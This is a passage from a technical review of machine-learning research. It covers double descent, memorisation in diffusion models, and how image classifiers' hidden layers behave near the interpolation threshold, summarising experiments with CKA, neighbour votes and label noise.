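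The marker is also somewhat uncertain. At its peak on CIFAR-10, only about 4% of the wider network's images were spurious. The share rose to about 6% when Pham and colleagues generated twice as many images, because a larger collection contains more matches. They also set the similarity thresholds by eye, separately for each training set size. I trust the direction of the shift much more than its size. A shift in this direction is still evidence against the pure data explanation, which predicts that the boundary does not move when only the width changes.

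### The peak in test loss and the start of memorisation

None of these experiments shows where the transition falls on a double descent curve. Buchanan and colleagues doubted that double descent carries over to diffusion models in any simple way. In ordinary regression, many solutions can fit the data perfectly, and training can pick a good one. A diffusion model has only one solution with the lowest training loss, however many parameters the model has, and that solution reproduces the training examples.

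That argument assumes the model sees each training image under every pattern of noise. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) instead gave each image a fixed number of noisy versions, m, and reused them throughout training. With m = 1, the task is ordinary regression. Standard training draws new noise every time the model sees an image, so m equals the number of passes through the data, which is around 2,000 for a well-known model trained on CIFAR-10.

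They first solved the case of a network with random, fixed hidden features, in which only the output weights are trained. Let p be the number of hidden features, n the number of training images, and m the number of noisy versions of each image. When m is well above 1, the test loss falls until p is about n, rises until p = nm, and then falls again to a plateau above its earlier minimum. With 1,000 images and eight noisy versions of each, the test loss starts to rise at about 1,000 hidden features and peaks at 8,000. With 2,000 versions of each, the rise starts in the same place, but the peak moves to two million.

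The peak's position can be explained by the same kind of count as in the reconstruction rule. The network has pd trained weights and must satisfy nmd equations to fit every noisy version exactly, which becomes possible at p = nm. The rise starts much earlier because the network can approach the memorising solution once it has about one hidden feature per image. Copying took over at the same scale in the model of Buchanan and colleagues, at 0.8 components per example.

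Urfin and colleagues measured the loss on the training images with fresh noise, which shows how far a network is from the memorising solution, and found that it became very small in the largest networks. Past the peak, networks depend less on the particular noise they saw, which lowers the test loss, but they also move closer to the solution that copies the training images, which keeps it high. A second descent in test loss can therefore accompany more memorisation, the reverse of the usual account. The effect is strongest when there is little noise left to remove. The test loss fell below its earlier minimum only in the regression case, with one noisy version per image, and the shift away from that pattern was already visible with two.

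Experiments with real U-Nets gave similar results. Urfin and colleagues trained networks with between 29,000 and 240 million parameters on small greyscale photographs from CelebA, for up to two million steps. The peak came roughly where the number of parameters equalled nmd, and it moved to larger networks when they increased either the number of photographs or the number of noisy versions. With 2,048 photographs of 1,024 pixels each and eight noisy versions of each photograph, nmd is about 17 million. They do not expect this match to hold in general, because convolutional networks reuse the same weights across an image.

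If it did hold for standard training on all of CIFAR-10, the peak would be at about 300 billion parameters. The larger of Pham and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had 36 million. This probably explains why Marion and Wu saw no peak in test loss in their CIFAR-10 sweep, where every step used fresh noise. Diffusion models in ordinary use are on the part of the curve before the peak, and they can start to memorise while still far from it.

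However, a rise in test loss does not show that a network has started to copy. Urfin and colleagues followed a U-Net with 1.8 million parameters whose test loss fell and then rose during training, but fewer than 0.1% of its generated images were copies at any point. They also describe a 2026 theoretical study by Hugo Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues, in which very wide networks start to overfit well before they generate copies.

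Conversely, a model can generate only copies of its training examples and still show almost no gap between training and test loss, the usual measure of overfitting. Buchanan and colleagues point out that a model that stores only a few of its training examples does badly on the rest of the training set and about equally badly on new data.

The test-loss peak and the start of memorisation therefore occur at different points, at least if memorisation means approaching the solution that copies the training set. In the network with fixed features, they are a factor of m apart, and an experimenter can move the peak by changing m without changing the images or the architecture. Since the hidden features in that network never change, the peak again does not indicate a change in representation. It is less clear where actual copying begins, because Urfin and colleagues did not report the share of copies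 for each size of U-Net.

Training length also moves the peak. In the U-Nets, the peak appeared only after enough training steps and then shifted towards narrower networks as training continued, much as Nakkiran and colleagues found for image classifiers. When Urfin and colleagues stopped each network at its lowest test loss, the peak disappeared, and networks with more parameters always did better.

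## Do the hidden layers of image classifiers change at the threshold?

The hidden layers of image classifiers change as the networks get larger, but the most conspicuous change has no clear link to the interpolation threshold. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) compared ResNets of many widths and depths. They found that a long run of consecutive layers in a very wide or very deep ResNet represents images in almost the same way, whereas the representation in a small ResNet keeps changing from the first layers to the last.

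### Long runs of near-identical layers

Two layers may have different numbers of units, so their activations cannot be compared directly. Nguyen and colleagues used a score called centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how the layers relate images to one another. For each layer, take a set of images and make a table with a row and a column for every image. Each entry is the dot product of two images' activations, which is large when the layer responds to them strongly and in the same way. Subtract the row and column averages, and call the resulting tables K and L. The score is then

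CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

with each sum running over all pairs of images. It is 1 if the two tables match up to a constant factor, and 0 if they have nothing in common. Reordering a layer's units or multiplying all its activations by a constant leaves the score unchanged.

Nguyen and colleagues computed this score for every pair of layers in a network and plotted the results as a square heatmap. In large networks, the heatmap showed a bright square of similar layers, which they called the block structure. They trained ten copies of each network, and the square appeared in every copy of the large ones, though its size and position varied.

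The layers inside a block seem to contribute little to a network's accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer. In a small network, the classifiers' accuracy rose steadily from the first layer to the last, but inside a block it hardly rose. Deleting layers from the middle of a network with a block barely reduced its test accuracy.

To test whether a network's absolute size matters or only its size relative to the data, they trained the same architectures on fewer images. Blocks then appeared in narrower and shallower networks that had not shown them on the full dataset, as the capacity explanation predicts.

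The number of classes also matters. On CIFAR-10, blocks appeared in 110-layer networks but not in 44-layer ones. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images, but its blocks appeared only in networks deeper than 164 layers. A label carries about 3.3 bits with ten classes and 6.6 bits with a hundred, so this result also fits the capacity explanation if capacity is measured in bits.

However, parameter count alone does not predict where blocks appear. A ResNet's parameter count grows roughly in proportion to its depth and to the square of its width, so a 110-layer network of standard width has only about three-quarters as many parameters as a 38-layer network twice as wide. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022), a follow-up by the same team, reports a block in the deeper network but not in the wider one.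 The wider network was also slightly more accurate, at 95.1% against 94.3%.

The test with less data may also have shortened training. Nguyen and colleagues trained their networks for 300 epochs in batches of 128 images, or about 117,000 updates on all 50,000 images. On a sample of 3,000, the same number of epochs would give about 7,000 updates. Repeating the test with equal numbers of updates would show whether the smaller dataset or the shorter training produced the blocks.

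Even if data size is the cause, the blocks do not mark the interpolation threshold. The networks already had more parameters than training images before any blocks appeared. Nguyen and colleagues compared degrees of overparameterisation and did not look for a peak in test error.

### A few images produce the blocks

The 2022 follow-up found that the layers in a block share their first principal component, a single direction in activation space that accounts for most of the variation between images. This changes what the blocks seem to mean, because CKA gives such a direction a great deal of weight. If one direction in each of two layers carries half the variance and ten others carry a twentieth each, and the layers agree perfectly along the first direction but not at all along the others, their CKA is still 0.25/0.275, or 0.91.

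Nguyen and colleagues looked for the images that lay furthest along this direction. A minority had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. In one ResNet with 164 layers, these dominant images all had blue backgrounds. In another with the same architecture but a different random initialization, the backgrounds were white. Plain blue images activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the photographs did, while plain white images had much less effect. The second network showed the opposite pattern.

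When the researchers left the most dominant 10% of images out of the comparison, without retraining the networks or changing their weights, the blocks disappeared in all three networks they examined. In one of them, leaving out 1% was enough. The blocks therefore come from a strong response to a small group of images, and the layers differ much more in how they represent the rest.

The researchers measured the activations on test images, which the network had never seen in training, so the blocks are not a sign that it has stored those images either. Many images share a background colour, so the dominant direction is closer to an ordinary feature than to a data-point feature, although the colour may differ between runs.

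The blocks also form too early for memorisation to explain them. In a 110-layer network, the first principal component began to account for most of the variance after about 30 updates. At 128 images each, those updates used fewer than 4,000 of the 50,000 training images. The shape of the heatmap changed little after epoch 20, but the set of dominant images kept changing until much later.

Several changes to training reduce or remove the blocks without making the network smaller or giving it more original images. Randomly altering the colours of the training images reduced them, as we would expect if the blocks come from background colour. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 also reduced them, especially in deep networks. The most direct test added a term to the training loss that penalises a layer when its first principal component explains more than 20% of the variance. This removed the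 blocks, and accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly.

| Training data | Network | Accuracy with standard training | Accuracy with the regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 164 layers, standard width | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38 layers, 10 times the width | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 224 layers, standard width | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | 56 layers, standard width | 77.8% | 79.2% |

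Capacity is therefore not the only cause of this change in representation. Under standard training, blocks appear only when a network is large relative to its data. But changing the loss or the batch size can prevent them in a network of the same size trained on the same images. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such changes can have other effects, so the small gains in accuracy may not come from removing the blocks.

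### Where networks place mislabelled images

Testing whether hidden layers change at the interpolation threshold itself requires training networks on both sides of it. Gu and colleagues trained three kinds of network this way, with random labels on 10% or 20% of the training images, and examined where each network's hidden layers placed the mislabelled images.

Suppose a training picture of a 3 has the label 8. A network that fits its training data exactly has to output 8 for this picture. Its last hidden layer could place the picture among the other 3s, with the output layer separating it from them, or among the 8s. For each mislabelled image, Gu and colleagues found the nearest correctly labelled images in the last hidden layer. Their measure, P, is the share of mislabelled images for which most of these neighbours belong to the image's true class.

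The test error of all three kinds of network rose to a peak near the threshold and then fell. P behaved differently in each.

| Network | Training images | P before or near the threshold | P in much wider networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 1 to 1,000 units | 4,000 from MNIST | About 70% | Nearly 100% |
| Five-layer convolutional, width 1 to 64 | 50,000 from CIFAR-10 | Rises to about 60%, then dips | About 60% |
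| ResNet18, width 1 to 64 | 50,000 from CIFAR-10 | Rises, then falls to zero | Zero |

Gu and colleagues expected the first pattern. They proposed that networks past the threshold isolate each mislabelled image among correctly labelled images of its true class. A new image that resembles the mislabelled one then has mostly correct neighbours, and the network is more likely to classify it correctly. The results from single-layer networks support this idea, and those from convolutional networks support it more weakly.

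The ResNet18 results contradict the idea that a second descent depends on mislabelled images staying with their true class, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. Once these networks could fit their training labels, the neighbours of nearly every mislabelled image belonged to the class it was wrongly assigned, yet test error fell past the peak. Two networks with similar error curves can therefore have hidden layers that change in opposite ways.

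The number of output weights may explain part of the difference. The widest single-layer network has 1,000 hidden units connected to ten outputs, or 10,000 output weights, for at most 800 mislabelled images, so its output layer has ample capacity to fit the exceptions. The standard ResNet18 has 512 units in its last hidden layer, and so only 5,120 output weights for up to 10,000 mislabelled images. Much of the sorting must therefore happen in earlier layers. But the widest convolutional network also ends in 512 units, and P stayed near 60% there, so the number of output weights cannot fully explain the difference. Gu and colleagues suggest that ResNets extract features more effectively because they have more layers and are easier to train.

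A high P doesn't necessarily mean the network has learned good features. Two pictures of a 3 usually have similar pixels, so they may well be neighbours in a wide hidden layer that training has barely changed. Measuring P in untrained networks of the same widths would show how much of the rise to nearly 100% came from learning.

The experiment also cannot show what happens without label noise, because P is defined only for mislabelled images. With no added noise, the test error of the single-layer networks fell steadily, without a peak.

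### How far separate runs agree

Another approach is to train the same network several times from different random starts and see how much the copies differ. Umar and colleagues trained ten copies at each width, using networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images and convolutional networks on all of CIFAR-10. They found that the mismatch between copies follows a double descent curve.

Their measure of mismatch is the information imbalance. For each of N test images, find its nearest neighbour in the hidden layer of copy A, then see how close that neighbour is in copy B. If it is also the nearest in B, its rank is 0. If 50 other images are nearer, its rank is 50. Then

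imbalance from A to B = (2/N) × average rank

Umar and colleagues used 2,000 test images, so an average rank of 50 gives an imbalance of 0.05. If the two layers had nothing in common, the average rank would be about 1,000 and the imbalance about 1.

With label noise, the imbalance between copies reached its first minimum at about the same width as test error did. Without added noise, the peaks in both imbalance and test error almost vanished on MNIST. Of the hidden-layer measures discussed here, the imbalance follows test error most closely.

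In very wide networks, the imbalance between copies fell towards zero at every noise level, but test error remained higher for networks trained on noisier labels.

The imbalance from one layer to another can differ from the imbalance in the reverse direction, which shows whether one layer contains more information than the other. In networks below the threshold, the layers learned from noisy labels were slightly more informative than those learned from clean labels. Just above it, the order reversed. This reversal is the closest these results come to showing an abrupt change near the threshold, but it is small, and the two kinds of layer become more alike as the networks grow.

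In a further experiment on MNIST, Umar and colleagues compared trained hidden layers with random, untrained ones. As they increased the number of parameters and training images together, keeping between 5 and 30 parameters per image, the layers trained on clean labels became nearly equivalent to the random layers. The mismatch between copies of a network may therefore fall past the threshold because wide layers keep most of the similarities already present in the images, rather than because every copy learns the same new features.

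Training can also make a wide layer worse than a random one. When Umar and colleagues gave every image a random label, the resulting hidden layers contained less information than random layers, and a classifier built on them to predict the true labels was less accurate. So memorising does alter what these layers represent, but the damage came from training on labels with no pattern, and it remained in networks far above the threshold.

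Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) compared runs by what the networks output in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*. They repeated the ResNet18 experiment of Nakkiran and colleagues, with either no label noise or 20%. They picked three training images at a time and recorded the class that the network assigned to each of 2,500 points on the plane of possible inputs passing through them.

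They computed two scores from these maps. The reproducibility score is the share of points to which two runs assign the same class, averaged over 500 planes. Two standard training runs of an ordinary ResNet18 on clean labels agree on about 84% of points. The fragmentation score is the number of separate regions on a plane, averaged over 1,000 planes.

With 20% label noise, test error among the small networks was lowest at width 4, and it peaked at width 10. Around width 10, the maps broke up into many small regions, in places that differed from run to run. By width 20 the regions had begun to merge, and at width 64 the boundaries were smooth and similar across runs.

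Somepalli and colleagues found that, from width 10 upwards, the typical distance from a mislabelled image to the edge of its region grew. At width 10 the network only just fitted the wrong label, and the image lay close to a boundary. At width 64 the image sat in the middle of its region. Test error fell even though these regions grew, so the improvement did not come from the regions shrinking and containing fewer test images. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that most of the peak comes from fragments that were not necessary for fitting the wrong labels.

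Linear regression is similarly unstable at the threshold. Since the maps show only outputs, we can't tell from them whether the hidden layers are unstable too. Like test error, an output measure can peak even when the features are fixed. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) shows this with random, untrained features and 512 training examples, a fifth of them mislabelled. A measure of how much information the fitted model expresses about its training set peaked when the number of features was about 512. A small weight penalty removed both this peak and the one in test error.

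### A peak in the output layer

The most direct test so far examines the last hidden layer's representation separately from how the output layer uses it. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at widths from 1 to 32 times their smallest, with 0%, 10% and 20% label noise and three random starts for each. They ignored the output layer and classified each new image by a vote among its nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer. The error of this vote measures how well the representation groups images by class. They also counted how often the vote differed from the network's own answer.

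The vote's error fell steadily as the networks got wider. Label noise raised the curve without changing its shape. Disagreement between the vote and the network peaked sharply near the interpolation threshold and then fell steeply. The hidden layer therefore already supported good classification at the threshold, but the output layer failed to use it.

Göring and colleagues describe test error as the sum of these two curves, but the sum is only an upper limit. If the vote is wrong on 10% of images and disagrees with the network on 15%, the network's error could be anywhere from 5% to 25%. Their main conclusion still holds. Every error the network makes is either on an image the vote also gets wrong or on one the vote gets right. Errors of the first kind can't exceed the vote's total, which falls steadily, so the rise in test error has to come mainly from the second kind.

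The vote has an advantage over the output layer because it can be right even when a few neighbours have wrong labels. Some of the gap at the threshold may reflect this tolerance for noise rather than the quality of the representation, but that would not explain why the vote keeps improving as the network gets wider.

That improvement seems to depend on learning. When Göring and colleagues applied the vote to CIFAR-10 images, its error was 63% in an untrained ResNet18 and 18% in one trained on ImageNet. Results from the single-layer networks of Umar and colleagues, whose trained layers became nearly equivalent to random ones, may therefore not apply to deeper networks.

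They also tested whether the grouping of images by class causes good generalisation. They trained networks with six layers of 1,024 units on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and added a penalty that pushes the representations of images from the same class apart. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, but test accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from guessing. The architecture and images were the same, so neither capacity nor the sample determined whether these networks generalised or only memorised. However, ordinary training contains nothing like this penalty.

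The steady improvement need not conflict with the results of Gu and colleagues, because the two studies measured different images. In Gu and colleagues' ResNet18s, mislabelled training images moved to the wrong class at the threshold, whereas Göring and colleagues measured images held out of training. A hidden layer can move memorised images while still grouping new images correctly. Kubo and colleagues saw something similar during training, when the representations of correctly and wrongly labelled images moved apart.

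The peak in mismatch between runs is also compatible with steady improvement. Two runs can both group frogs with frogs but differ in which frogs they place closest together. That difference would affect the imbalance measure but not a vote by class.

Whether hidden layers change at the threshold therefore depends on the measure. Agreement between runs gets worse near the peak in test error and then recovers. The treatment of mislabelled images can change sharply at the threshold, but how it changes depends on the architecture. The grouping of new images by class, the measure closest to learning shared features, improves gradually and has no peak. None of these measures distinguishes directions that stand for single training images from directions that stand for shared properties, so they do not rule out a switch like the one in the toy network. They do show that the peak in a classifier's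 test error is poor evidence for such a switch.

Label noise makes the changes near the threshold much larger, but some of them may occur without it. On clean labels, Somepalli and colleagues still found a small peak in fragmentation at about width 7 and a slight dip in agreement between runs, although test error showed no double descent. A network's behaviour can therefore become less stable near the threshold without a visible peak in test error.

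When a fifth of the labels were wrong, the peak moved from width 7 to width 10, although the photographs were the same. The number of parameters grows with roughly the square of the width, so the networks at the new peak had about twice as many parameters. With noisy labels, it also took a wider network to bring the training error to zero. Wrong labels give the network more to store, so these results fit a capacity limit measured in bits better than a fixed ratio of parameters to images. But they concern where the outputs are unstable, and the corresponding test for hidden layers would need to vary the number of images as well as the width.
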